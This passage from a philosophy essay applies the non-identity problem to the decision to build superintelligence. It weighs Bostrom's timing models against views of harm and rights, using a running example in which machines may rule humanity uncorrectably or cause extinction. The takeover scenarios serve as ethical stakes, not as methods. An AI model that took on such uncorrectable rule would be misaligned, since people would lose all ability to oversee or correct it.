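This is the best evidence so far, and it suggests that few people become less generous merely because their choice changes who benefits. But the games only imitate the problem, because all the possible recipients already exist. Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota also asked about Depletion directly. They report that most participants thought we can harm future generations, and that more thought so after reading an explanation of the non-identity problem. But they describe the first question inconsistently, in one place as the claim that depletion does not harm future generations and in another as the claim that it does, so the comparison is weak evidence.

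None of this refutes Boonin, whose theory predicts that most people will find these choices wrong. But because the surveys show that most people share Parfit's verdict, it can't be dismissed as a peculiarity of philosophers, at least for now.

### Counting only existing people

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) also leaves later people out of the calculation, but without arguing that they have no complaint. Bostrom rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and instead compares it to a risky operation that a patient with a fatal illness is considering. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

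His first model compares launching at once with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If launching carries a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

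(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97%.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The model also has only two outcomes, death for everyone or a very long life. A long, comfortable life without self-government would therefore count as a success, unless one adjusts for quality of life.

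### How long to wait

The choice between now and never leaves out the option of launching later, when the technology is safer. Bostrom's second model includes it. He assumes that people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year until the launch, which gives the same 40 years of remaining life, and that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk saves more expected years of life than ordinary deaths take away. His formula for the best delay is

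*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe if we launched today, *r* is the continuous rate at which that risk declines, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. These are some of the delays the formula gives:

| Risk today | Safety work removes 2% of the remaining risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
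|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch at once | launch at once | 7 months |
| 20% | launch at once | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 19.7 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense only when the danger is great and safety improves at a moderate or slow pace. If safety improves quickly, the work is soon done and the wait is shorter. But slow progress can also favour an early launch, because waiting achieves so little.

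In the running example, Build Now gives existing people 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 expected years each. Under Wait, just over half of them die during the thirty years, at the model's death rate. The survivors face a risk of only 2%, but the average across all existing people falls to about 670 years. A government that wanted only to maximise the life expectancy of existing people would choose Build Now.

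The death rate of 2.5% is too high for the near future, however. Applied to 8 billion people, it means 200 million deaths a year, but the actual figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. The risk of dying rises with age and much of the world's population is young, so a constant rate counts many deaths too early. Using the actual rate can change the answer from launching at once to waiting. Suppose the risk today is 20% and falls by about 5% of itself each year, roughly the pace at which 10% would shrink to 2% in thirty years. A year's delay then gains the average person about 15 expected years through greater safety. They lose 28 years from the delay at the model's death rate, but only about 9 at the actual one. If the risk today is 10%, as under Build Now, launching at once is still slightly better even at the actual rate.

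Bostrom also tries applying a discount rate, which gives less weight to years further in the future. The prospect of living for centuries then counts for less, while the danger of dying soon keeps almost all of its weight. With a 3% rate, the best delay for a risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year rises from 8 months to about 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, the best choice in the same case is to launch at once.

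Risk aversion makes waiting more attractive. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, which suggests that they value the first decades they have left more than later ones. Bostrom models this with a moderate degree of risk aversion taken from health economics, and finds that the best delays get longer but the overall pattern stays the same. A rough calculation with the same figure lowers the tolerable risk in his first model from 97% to about 93%. It would be lower still for someone much more cautious than the people in the health economics studies.

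He then distinguishes the time before superintelligence is possible from any pause between that point and its release. He expects safety research to go fastest just after researchers have a finished system to study. If he is right, it is often best to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years. A longer wait could be worthwhile if other medical advances were about to cut the death rate. The old and the sick have less time left than the young, so their interests usually favour an earlier release.

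Bostrom leaves the impersonal perspective, which takes account of all the people who might exist, to later papers. He also says that the analysis does not imply any particular policy by itself, since nobody can simply set the date of superintelligence and a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Such a pause might drive development into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban.

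### Whom the restriction leaves out

Bostrom calls his perspective "person-affecting", but it is narrower than the person-affecting restriction in Parfit's argument. Parfit's version covers everyone who does or will exist, including the child wounded by broken glass and, if a life can be worse than no life, later people in misery. Bostrom's models count neither the child nor the later people. Boonin's arguments therefore do not justify the narrower restriction. Someone who accepts every premise of the non-identity argument still has to consider the 1% chance that Build Now leads to misery.

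The narrower restriction also makes the answer depend on the date of the calculation, since a government that repeated it in 2056 would have to include billions of people it had ignored in 2026.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that Bostrom states his restriction openly, but holds him responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. He fears that politicians or the heads of AI companies will treat it as advice. He also complains that Bostrom never discusses consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should approve before anyone builds superintelligence, though he does not ask for everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban.

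Comparing the launch of superintelligence to surgery strengthens this objection. A surgeon who has calculated that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's permission, and a launch would affect everyone, including those who refused. Bostrom could answer that a ban would also be imposed on people who had not agreed to it, some of whom would die waiting for a cure. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks delay needs no justification, but it does not show that a favourable calculation can replace a vote.

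Häggström also objects that the models leave out much of what existing people want. He suspects that most people would think the question mad if someone offered them a thousand years of life in return for even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe. Many also care about future generations, as he does. Bostrom discusses concern for other people, but only for those already alive. He argues that the old who want more time for their grandchildren roughly balance the young who want a cure for their grandparents. He mentions in a footnote that people may have preferences about possible future generations, but does not include them in his calculations.

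This second objection is useful to the campaigner who speaks for humanity's future. If a woman alive today wants her great-grandchildren to govern themselves, whoever they turn out to be, Build Now may frustrate something that matters to her, and she exists under both options. Even a count limited to existing people's interests is incomplete if it ignores this one. But the objection protects later people only as long as people like her care whether they govern themselves.

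Another objection applies the same reasoning to the past. Suppose someone had offered the people of 1800 a drug with a 90% chance of killing them all and a 10% chance of letting them live for 1,400 years. A 10% chance of 1,400 years is worth 140 expected years, far more than they had left, so by the first model they should have taken it. The calculation would not have included anyone born since 1800. The problem arises even without extinction. If the drug had been perfectly safe for them but had left every later generation with lives barely worth living, the case for taking it under this model would have been even stronger.

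A defender can reply that we would have had no complaint in either case. If everyone had died, we would never have been born, and if the drug had merely spoiled the world, different people would be living in it. This reply is consistent, but anyone who accepts it must also believe that the people of 1800 had no reason to hesitate except for their own sake.

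## Testing a complaint of harm: bad conditions and lives below a minimum

Ada, at level 40, has no complaint on the comparative account of harm, which is premise 3 of the non-identity argument. Some philosophers think this account is too narrow, because we can also harm people *non-comparatively*, by putting them in a bad condition even if they would not otherwise have been better off. If Build Now harmed Ada in this way, she has a complaint, and a campaigner who speaks for people like her is voicing a real complaint.

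### The gold bar

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin defended this idea in 1999 with a case about a gift. A rich man who cannot contact some people he wants to benefit drops gold bars to them from a plane. One bar hits and injures a man, who keeps the gold. The gold doesn't make his injury hurt any less, but it benefits him far more than the injury sets him back, so he is better off overall than if the plane had never come. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shiffrin argues that he has still suffered a harm, and that the gold merely compensates him for it.

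Shiffrin also considers when we may harm people without their consent. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die, because the operation prevents a greater harm than it causes. But the gold did not save the man on the ground from anything. It was a mere benefit, a good thing he could have done without. Shiffrin claims that we need someone's consent to seriously harm them in order to give them a mere benefit, even a large one.

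Parents do something similar when they create a person who will enjoy many good things but will also fall ill, grieve and die. They cannot ask that person first. Shiffrin thinks having a child is less morally innocent than we usually think, though she does not argue that people should stop having children.

The gold bar case shows that a benefit does not cancel a harm. But the man was uninjured before the bar hit him and would have stayed that way, so in one respect he is worse off than he would otherwise have been. His case therefore doesn't settle Ada's, because it leaves open whether someone can suffer a harm when they would not have been in a better condition otherwise.

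### A list of bad conditions

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that an act can harm a person even if they would not otherwise have existed. In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (2004), she proposes that an act harms a person if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity. *Harming as Causing Harm* (2009) revises the list to pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death. She suggests that these conditions are bad because they are worse than the normal healthy state of a human being. So her account still involves a comparison, but with a healthy life rather than with what would otherwise have happened to the person.

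Harman applies the account to a lax policy on nuclear waste. The policy saves people some inconvenience now, gives many people cancer centuries later, and changes who is born. A defender could say that the people with cancer would never have existed without the policy, and that the good things in their lives outweigh the cancer. Harman accepts that the policy benefits them. But if we rejected it, other people would exist and enjoy similar benefits, so these benefits are no reason to prefer the policy. The only remaining reason for it is the inconvenience it saves, which has to be weighed against the cancer.

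The same reasoning counts against Build Now. Its supporters cannot defend it by pointing to the good lives it would create, because Wait would create slightly more later people in expectation, with better lives on average. They would have to point to what existing people gain, which could be far more than convenience. In her later paper, Harman denies that the hardship of remaining childless can justify would-be parents in harming a child, because we generally may not harm others to spare ourselves. Existing people who hoped superintelligence would cure them would have to explain why their case was different.

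It is less clear that Build Now harms Ada. People in misery presumably suffer several of the conditions on Harman's list, but Ada is healthy and comfortable. She will have ordinary aches and will eventually die, as would the people at level 80 under Wait. Unlike them, she lives in a world run by machines that nobody can correct, but Harman does not list anything like that. Harman does count the hardships of slavery as harms to a child born into it, but those hardships typically include forced labour and violence, which Ada does not suffer. The list is not meant to be complete, but anyone who wanted to add lack of self-government would have to show that it is bad even for someone whose life is otherwise pleasant.

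A condition supports a complaint only if the decision also caused it. In *Harming and Procreating*, Hanser accepts that people who choose a risky energy policy harm the people its radiation later reaches. He questions whether parents harm a disabled child in the same way when they could have conceived a different, healthy child instead. Build Now is closer to the energy policy, because the companies make the machines that constrain Ada's life.

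### A minimum level

Lukas Meyer and Eduardo Rivera-López set a minimum, so they don't need a list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Rivera-López holds that bringing a child into existence harms the child if their quality of life falls below "some normal threshold", even if their life is worth living. Meyer defends a similar view, but he also says future people have a claim to enough, which makes his view partly a theory of rights.

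The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock, in *Wrongful Life and Procreative Decisions* (2009), calls her version the "decent minimum". A life meets this standard if it holds a reasonable promise of the things that make human lives good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships with others. She argues that parents wrong a child if they knowingly conceive one who will lack many of these things when they could have avoided doing so. She mostly writes of wronging rather than harming, which avoids the dispute about what "harm" means, but in one place she calls such a conception both a harm and a wrong.

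Steinbock argues that the minimum should be higher than a life barely worth living because we should set a higher standard for starting a life than for continuing one. People who are already alive usually want to go on living, even in terrible conditions, and they lose something by dying, whereas nobody loses anything by never being conceived. So a condition that would never justify ending an infant's life can still be a good reason not to conceive a child who would have it.

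Steinbock also describes a couple who have a second son, Donor, only so that he can provide bone marrow and perhaps a kidney for their first son, whom they love. They treat Donor decently but suppress any affection for him, in case it stops them from using his organs. He does not regret being born. She thinks they wronged him anyway, and it is hard to disagree.

On the threshold view, a later person in the running example has a complaint if the decision causes them to live below level M, even if their life is worth living and they would not otherwise have existed. The table applies this rule to the example's assumed outcomes.

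| Minimum (M) | Expected complaints under Build Now | Expected complaints under Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 billion | 0 |
| 50 | 3.0 billion | 0.8 billion |
| 90 | 9.0 billion | 9.8 billion |

If the minimum is 50, everyone in misery or in comfort without self-government has a complaint, so the chance that all 10 billion later people have one is 30% under Build Now and 8% under Wait. If the minimum is 30, only those in misery have a complaint, and the threshold view adds nothing to the comparative account. Ada's complaint depends entirely on whether the minimum is above or below 40.

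In the last row, Wait produces more complaints than Build Now although its outcomes are better. Even a flourishing life falls below a minimum of 90, so everyone who is born has a complaint. More people are born under Wait because humanity is more likely to survive. A government that aimed only to minimise complaints would have a reason to prefer extinction. Complaints can be evidence against a choice, but just counting them is a poor way to decide.

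It is also odd that moving the minimum from 40 to 41 creates 2.9 billion expected complaints, particularly when levels can be compared only roughly. One could reduce the jump by also measuring how far each life falls short of the minimum. Multiplying the number of people by their shortfall gives 6 billion under Build Now for a minimum of 40, 9 billion for a minimum of 41, and 36 billion for a minimum of 50 (compared with 8 billion under Wait). On this measure, someone at level 40 has a slight complaint if the minimum is 41 and a more serious one if it is 50. But the minimum still determines whether Ada has any complaint.

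Steinbock's version also depends on what the decision-makers could foresee. She says the mere possibility of hardship does not make it wrong to have a child. If the minimum is 30, a person born after Build Now has about a 1 in 90 chance of falling below it, so the government might be able to claim it gave later people a reasonable promise of a decent life. If the minimum is 50, the chance is 1 in 3, compared with about 1 in 12 under Wait, and the government could hardly make that claim.

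### Where to set the minimum

One could set the minimum by basic needs, roughly as Steinbock does. She expects wide agreement that a child who is blind, deaf, paralysed and profoundly cognitively disabled falls well below the minimum and that a child with asthma is well above it, but disagreement about conditions such as cystic fibrosis. She also warns that even a serious disability does not imply a life below the minimum. Ada can enjoy herself, learn and love people, so she seems to be comfortably above it. On this standard, a minimum of 30 is more plausible than one of 50.

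A second possibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia mentions, is to set the minimum at average wellbeing. If this is the average of Ada's own time, nobody falls below it in the comfortable outcome, where everyone is at level 40, or even in the misery outcome, where everyone is also exactly average. If it is the average at the time of the decision, people have a complaint only if they are worse off than we are now. Suppose today's average is 35. Then Ada, at level 40, has no complaint, even though a different decision would have led to other people living at level 80 instead of her generation. The average is also a demanding standard for existing people, because it would imply that parents harm the many children born today who will have below-average lives.

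The most demanding of these standards sets the minimum at what was achievable. By this standard, Ada, at 40, has a complaint because the government could have aimed for 80. But 80 was achievable only for other people, so setting the minimum there means comparing her life with theirs and concluding that theirs would have been better. That may be a good objection to Build Now, but it is not obviously Ada's objection.

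Steinbock doubts that parents should have to give their children much more than a decent minimum, because the higher the standard, the harder it is to believe that people who cannot meet it must give up having children. A government can choose Wait without asking humanity to give up having descendants, so it could reasonably be held to a higher standard. Steinbock allows something similar for a couple who could have a different child later. But she thinks a better alternative can show only that the parents acted wrongly, not that the child was harmed. A higher minimum for governments that can wait would therefore support the judgement that the government acted wrongly without showing that Ada was harmed.

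### Superintelligence as a gift

Shiffrin's point about consent is a good reply to a company that defends Build Now by arguing that later generations will inherit cures and enormous wealth, and will surely think these were worth the loss of self-government. The man hit by the gold bar may also think the gold was worth the injury, but the rich man still had no right to make that trade for him.

The reply is most convincing on behalf of existing people who are healthy and comfortable and do not want to take part. For people who are dying, Bostrom's comparison with a risky operation fits better than the gold bar. The company cannot make the same argument about Ada, because when the government decides, she does not exist and is in no danger from which superintelligence could save her. On Shiffrin's account, whatever superintelligence gives her is a mere benefit.

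Nobody can ask Ada for her consent, but the same is true of the people who would be born under Wait, and they will also suffer ordinary illnesses and die. If harm without consent were always wrong, both options would be wrong. The consent principle can favour Wait only if we also consider how much harm each option imposes and how likely that harm is. It then gives a strong reason to avoid the 1% chance of misery, but it gives a reason to spare people like Ada only if lack of self-government is a harm, which the principle cannot establish.

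It does weaken one defence of Build Now. If Ada has suffered a serious harm, the company cannot dismiss her complaint just by pointing out how rich she is.

### Surgeons and parents

Surgery is the usual counterexample to non-comparative accounts of harm. A surgeon who removes a swollen appendix causes pain and damages the patient's body, yet most people would say she helps the patient rather than harms him. The comparative account explains this easily, since the patient would otherwise have died. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks whether we really want to blur the difference between opening someone's chest for no reason and opening it to repair the heart.

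Harman replies that the surgeon does harm the patient, but permissibly, because the operation prevents a greater harm. Opening a chest for no reason prevents no harm, so it is wrong. In her later paper, Harman adds that this explains why surgery is a last resort and why a surgeon must be confident that an operation is justified before starting. This answer is reasonable because, although it means giving up a common way of speaking, it still distinguishes the surgeon from someone who attacks people with a knife.

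In response to an objection from Hanser, Harman also discusses a surgeon who improves a patient's eyesight from very bad to fairly bad. The surgeon put the patient in a bad condition, so on a simple reading of Harman's account, the surgeon harmed him. Harman answers that the patient was already visually impaired. If the surgeon only removes part of what was blocking his sight, she has not caused his impairment, and Harman's account does not imply that she harmed him.

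Parents are a harder case. John Harris holds that we harm people whenever we are responsible for their being in a harmful condition. Steinbock objects that nearly all of us would then harm our children, since we pass on genes for short sight, acne or allergies. She compares a woman who smokes during pregnancy and gives her child asthma with a woman who has asthma herself and passes on the risk. The smoker could have had the same child without asthma, but the other woman could have avoided the risk only by not having that child. It seems wrong to say both women harmed their children equally. Harris replies that parents are morally responsible only if they knew of the risk and could realistically have had a better-off child instead.

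Harman accepts that ordinary parents harm their children, but thinks the good things in an ordinary life justify harms that are not too severe. She also thinks some harms are so bad that nothing could justify them, and gives the example of a child who would have a good life except for a disease that causes a year of agony like torture. On her view it would be wrong to conceive that child, even though their life might well be worth living overall.

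A high minimum leads to a similar problem about the past. If the minimum is 50, and most people in earlier centuries lived well below 50, then nearly all past parents harmed their children, though most could not have given them better lives. Steinbock refuses to conclude that very poor people should not have children. Her reason is that they are already victims of injustice and the rest of us should improve their conditions. A defender of the minimum can say that past parents did cause harm, but had a good justification or at least an excuse. The government in the running example could not say that it had no better option.

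### Sarah and Clare

Parfit doubted that harm of this kind matters morally. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) compares two women. Any child Sarah conceives will have a disease that has no effect until it kills them at forty. Clare's child will have the same disease if she conceives now, but if she waits two months, she will have a different child who lives to eighty. Most people think Sarah may have a child and Clare should wait. Yet if Clare does not wait, she treats her child as Sarah treats hers. Parfit concludes that Clare's choice is wrong because she could have had a child who lived longer, not because of what she did to the child she has.

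Harman discusses a similar pair of women who each conceive a deaf child, one because of a temporary condition and the other because of a permanent one. She thinks both women harm their children equally. But the woman with the temporary condition could have avoided the harm by waiting two months, while the other could have avoided it only by never having a child of her own. According to Harman, harm rarely explains by itself why an act is wrong, because we must also know what reasons there were for it. Many ordinary complaints work this way. A pedestrian injured by a swerving driver has a much weaker complaint if the driver swerved to avoid a group of children.

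This answers the charge that the harm is irrelevant, but the complaint may still depend mostly on the alternative. Clare has little reason to conceive now because she could wait and have a different child with a longer life. Similarly, if Ada says that the government had no good reason to harm her, her case depends largely on the better lives that other people could have had.

Another objection is that people cannot complain about an act if they do not regret it, and Ada may be glad that the government chose Build Now. Harman rejects this with the example of a man whose imprisonment in a Nazi concentration camp deepened his understanding so much that his life went better overall. Harman is right that the Nazis wronged him terribly, even though he does not wish that it had never happened. But unlike Ada, he lost years of freedom that he would otherwise have had.

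In her later paper Harman accepts that this difference matters. Someone who deafens a hearing child causes a bad condition and also deprives the child of a life without it, whereas someone who conceives a child who can only be born deaf causes the condition without depriving the child of a hearing life. Harman thinks this makes the harm only slightly less serious. She may well be right about pain, which is awful whether or not the person would otherwise have been free of it. Her view is less convincing for the lack of self-government, because much of what is bad about lacking something is being deprived of it. People in misery therefore have a strong complaint of non-comparative harm, while Ada has at best a weaker one.

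### Wrongful-life suits

Courts have faced a version of this question in *wrongful-life* suits, in which someone acting for a child with a serious genetic or chromosomal disorder sues medical professionals who failed to warn the parents of the risk or to test for it properly. McMahan (2001), in *Wrongful Life*, imagines a couple who ask for screening because one of them may carry a gene that causes cognitive impairment. The physician negligently assures them there is no risk. If they then have a child with the impairment, better screening would probably have led them to have a different child, or none, and it would not have given this child a healthier life.

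According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most courts have rejected such claims, because negligence law requires that the defendant made the claimant worse off. In effect, these courts have refused to award damages for non-comparative harm. Ada would probably face the same obstacle if she sued the companies that built superintelligence, even if she proved that they had ignored every warning.

These rulings are weaker evidence about morality. Steinbock points out that the suits mainly concern whether a child should receive compensation, while her question is whether the parents had a duty not to conceive. Damages for negligence usually aim to put the claimant in the position they would have been in if the defendant had been careful, but a child who would not have existed with proper care has no such position. A judge could therefore refuse damages and still think the physician wronged the child.

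### Losses above the minimum

Clare's child lives well for forty years, and such a life is above any plausible minimum. If Clare acted wrongly, the threshold view cannot explain why. Nor can it explain why Parfit's Lesser Depletion would be wrong, since later people in that case are still better off than we are now. They would have a complaint only if the minimum were higher than our own quality of life, and then we would have to accept that our parents harmed most of us by having us.

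Suppose superintelligence turned out well enough for everyone to live at level 55, but thirty years of preparation would have led to different people living at 80. If the minimum is 50, nobody at 55 has a complaint. Yet the gap between 55 and 80 is two and a half times the gap between 40 and 50, which was enough to give Ada a complaint. A defender of the threshold view can reply that it covers only the worst cases and that other principles must cover the rest, but many campaigners worry about this kind of loss.

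Steinbock recognises the problem when she discusses a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a baby. The baby's life would probably be above the decent minimum, and if the girl waited she would have a different child. Steinbock still thinks that having the baby now would be unfair to the baby. She explains why by citing the philosopher James Woodward, who argues that the girl would wrong her child by taking on duties to the child that she has good reason to think she cannot fulfil.

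## Testing a complaint that a right was violated

Woodward's objection to the fourteen-year-old girl depends on what she owes her child, not on how well his life goes. If something similar is true of building superintelligence, Ada could have a complaint even though Build Now did not make her worse off and her life, at level 40, is good.

### Wronged but no worse off

In Woodward's best-known example, an airline refuses to sell a ticket to a man called Smith because he is black. The plane crashes and everyone on board dies. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the airline still wronged him. Woodward explains, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that racial discrimination is unfair and stigmatises people, whatever the effect on their other interests.

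But the airline did not know that the plane would crash, which may matter. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagines a drunk driver who causes a crash in which you lose a leg. A year later war breaks out, and the injury keeps you out of the army, where you would have died. We still blame the driver, because he could not have known that he was saving your life. By contrast, a government that understands the non-identity problem knows in advance that its choice will not be worse for later people with lives worth living.

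In *Children's rights and the non-identity problem*, Magnusson (2018) gives an example that avoids this difficulty. A factory in a poor country pays its workers too little for dangerous work. They have no better job available, so the factory leaves them better off, and its owner may know this. He still wrongs them by underpaying them. But he could have paid the same workers more, whereas no choice open to the government would have given Ada a better life.

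In Kavka's slave child case, the parents who sell Harry before conceiving him know what they are doing and have no realistic way to give the same child a better start. Most people think they wrong him, and a natural explanation is that everyone has a right not to be born a slave. Boonin could reply that Harry's case is itself in dispute, so it cannot establish the right by itself. But the cases of Smith and the factory workers show that we can wrong existing people without making them worse off, so anyone who denies that people like Harry can be wronged in this way has to explain how they differ from existing people.

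In *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, Hurley and Weinberg argue that the problem lies in moral theories that treat every moral reason as a reason to bring about the best outcome. Such theories cannot explain how Harry's parents wronged him in particular, but a theory can if it holds that some reasons come from what we owe to each person, regardless of outcomes.

The philosopher David Velleman describes what parents owe more generally. He thinks life is a predicament for which parents must equip their children, and that a child has a right to be born into good enough circumstances. In his view, being born to a fourteen-year-old mother does not meet that standard. He also says that parents must create a child with due consideration for the child's humanity.

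A government that took a 30% chance of uncorrectable machines to save thirty years arguably showed later people little consideration. But it was equally careless about everyone, so this complaint would belong to all 9.0 billion expected later people under Build Now, including those who flourish at level 80. They could say that the government gambled with their lives, but this seems only a mild rebuke. Ada needs a right that her actual circumstances violate, and "good enough" is as hard to define as Steinbock's decent minimum. Magnusson's list of what every child is entitled to includes health, food, shelter, protection from abuse and adequate parental care, all of which Ada had.

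### The Risky Policy

People more clearly have a right not to be killed, and Parfit's Risky Policy case involves killing. A community must choose between two energy policies. Both are completely safe for at least two centuries, but one involves burying nuclear waste, which creates risks for the further future. The risky policy also gives people a somewhat higher standard of living in the meantime. The community chooses it, and two centuries later leaked radiation kills and injures thousands of people. They all had lives worth living, and none of them would have existed under the safe policy.

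Parfit compares the Risky Policy with a lazy technician whose failure to check a tank of nuclear waste causes the same catastrophe two centuries later. We can assume that the same people would have been born whether or not he checked the tank, so he made his victims worse off. The community that chose the Risky Policy did not make its victims worse off, but Parfit is inclined to think that the objection to its choice is just as strong. He thinks this objection must mention the different people who could have lived safely instead. Someone who believes in rights can explain the objection more simply by saying that the community caused the deaths of people who had a right not to be killed.

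The radiation case is the closest classic case to building superintelligence. In both, people adopt a dangerous technology because it improves their own lives, although they can foresee the danger, and the technology outlasts them. If Build Now leads to 150 comfortable years and then the machines kill everyone, those who die will have the same complaint as the radiation victims.

The parallel is weaker in other respects. The Risky Policy is safe for the people who choose it, whereas superintelligence might kill the people who build it. Later generations could guard nuclear waste or dig it up, but nobody can correct the machines in Ada's world. The victims of nuclear waste get nothing from it, while Ada owes her health and wealth to the machines that govern her. A defender of Build Now can therefore say more in reply to her complaint.

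The biggest difference is that nobody kills Ada, because extinction in the running example happens at once and kills only existing people. A later person can appeal to the right not to be killed only if we change the example, as in the case of the 150 comfortable years. Otherwise Ada must appeal to a right that someone can violate without killing or impoverishing her.

### Rights before birth

Some philosophers deny that future people have any rights against us, because only someone who exists can hold a right and Ada does not exist yet. Magnusson answers with a case from Joel Feinberg. A criminal hides a bomb in a kindergarten and sets the timer for six years. The explosion kills a class of five-year-olds, none of whom existed when he set the timer. Although they had no rights then, they had them when the bomb went off. He had every reason to expect children in the room, so it would be absurd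 to say that he violated nobody's rights.

Feinberg's five-year-olds would presumably have existed without the bomb, but Ada would not have existed without Build Now. This difference is decisive for Heyd, because he thinks rights belong to identifiable people.

Magnusson replies that people have rights because of the kind of beings they are and how they stand in relation to others. The airline owed Smith equal treatment as a citizen, and it would have owed Jones or Brown the same. A government can likewise know what interests future people will have without knowing who they will be. Ada will have rights if she is born, but nobody will have neglected her rights if she never is. Her future rights therefore give the government a reason not to create a world in which they would be violated, but no reason to make sure she exists.

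This is a good answer to Heyd, because it explains how the government can have a duty before there is anyone to whom it owes that duty. We still have to work out what rights Ada has.

### The right to take part in government

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to take part in their country's government, directly or through freely chosen representatives. Magnusson argues that if children have certain rights once they exist, future children have a right to be born into conditions where others can fulfil those rights. If we extend his argument from children's welfare to political rights, Build Now violates Ada's right to take part in government, since she will never have a chance to exercise it.

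A defender of Build Now could compare self-government to a resource such as oil. Parfit argues that nobody has a right to a share of a particular resource. If we use it up but invent technology that gives our successors the same range of opportunities, they have no grounds to object. Similarly, perhaps people want a say in government mainly because it protects them from incompetent and cruel rulers. If the machines rule well, they protect Ada better than a vote would.

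Whether this comparison works depends on whether self-government is valuable only as a means. If a colony's foreign governors ran better schools and hospitals than the inhabitants could, many inhabitants would still want independence, and we would not think them confused for wanting it even if they knew the services were better. But they may want it partly because foreign rule treats them as inferior to another group of people, whereas the machines treat all people alike. Ada's right to take part in government is plausible but less certain than Harry's right not to be a slave.

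### The right not to live under unaccountable power

Ada could also object that the machines answer to nobody. A slave with a kind master is still a slave, because the master can stop being kind whenever he likes. Similarly, even if the machines consulted Ada about everything and nearly always did what she asked, they could ignore her tomorrow, and she could do nothing about it. The right not to be subject to such power covers a case that the right to take part in government might miss, in which people vote on everything but the machines can disregard the result.

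It also helps to explain what would put things right. If people could switch the machines off but had not wanted to for a hundred years, their daily lives might be just like Ada's, but they would have no complaint of this kind.

Ada's complaint is against the government and companies that put the machines in charge. One could object that everyone lives at the mercy of things that nobody can correct, such as the weather, but nobody chose to give the weather that power. A better objection is that unaccountable power matters only because it is dangerous. Perhaps nothing would be wrong with the machines' power if everyone knew for certain that they would always treat people well. The government didn't know this when it chose Build Now, since it accepted a 1% chance of misery. But the objection would become stronger if the machines went on treating people well for centuries.

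Wait does not fully protect either right, because it has an 8% chance of leading to comfort without self-government. If later people have a right against any risk of such a world, both options violate it, and only a permanent ban would respect it. More plausibly, they have a right against a substantial risk that we could avoid with a reasonable sacrifice. Build Now then looks much worse than Wait, because it has a 30% chance of leading to a world without self-government. Whether thirty years of delay is a reasonable sacrifice depends on what existing people would lose.

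### If the comfortable outcome were better

An appeal to self-government differs from setting a minimum level for a life. To see the difference, suppose people in the comfortable outcome live at level 70 instead of 40 but still have no control over the machines. The table shows how many later people could complain, using a minimum of 50 for complaints about welfare.

| Expected number of later people | Comfortable outcome at 40 | Comfortable outcome at 70 |
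|---|---|---|
| Below 50 under Build Now | 3.0 billion | 0.1 billion |
| Below 50 under Wait | 0.8 billion | 0 |
| Without self-government under Build Now | 3.0 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Without self-government under Wait | 0.8 billion | 0.8 billion |

Raising the level to 70 removes the complaint about welfare for everyone except people in misery, but leaves every complaint about self-government in place. No amount of extra wealth would remove those complaints, just as a large cheque to Smith would not have made the airline's refusal acceptable.

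A right usually protects one particular interest rather than a person's wellbeing as a whole. A thief who robs a millionaire violates her right to her property even if she remains much better off than most people. So treating a violation of Ada's rights as a separate complaint need not be double counting, even though her level of 70 already takes into account anything bad for her about living under the machines.

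The same feature limits how much rights can help later people. Like the threshold view, an appeal to rights seems unable to explain what would be wrong with a self-governing world at level 55 when different people could have lived at 80. Parfit thinks that on any plausible theory of rights, the people in Lesser Depletion have no right to a higher quality of life than they have. This is partly why he concludes that an appeal to rights cannot wholly solve the non-identity problem.

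### Would people waive the right?

Parfit also argues that people who are glad to be alive may waive any rights they have against the act that led to their existence. He describes a middle-aged man who wrote an angry letter to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother was fourteen when she had him, and his early years were hard for both of them, but his life was now well worth living. If we told him that his mother had violated his right to a good start in life, he could answer that he waived it. Parfit compares him to someone who proposes marriage and can then hardly complain that the person who accepts is invading his privacy.

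Velleman denies that being glad to exist waives a birthright, and Magnusson explains in more detail why it might not. When a surgeon saves an unconscious patient, we assume the patient would have consented, because he already has an interest in surviving. But before Ada's conception, there is nobody with an interest in being born.

Magnusson does not think Ada's later approval would settle the matter either. Suppose members of a cult find a man unconscious and brainwash him into joining. They can be confident he will thank them afterwards, but they have still wronged him. Magnusson thinks that being alive also distorts people's judgement, because it makes never having existed look like a loss, although there would have been nobody to lose anything.

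The comparison with brainwashing seems unfair to the man who wrote to *The Times*, because he had good reason to be glad and knew what his childhood had been like. The comparison fits Ada better. If the machines run her school and choose her news, they may have taught her to approve of them. Her approval would then be poor evidence that she had waived any right.

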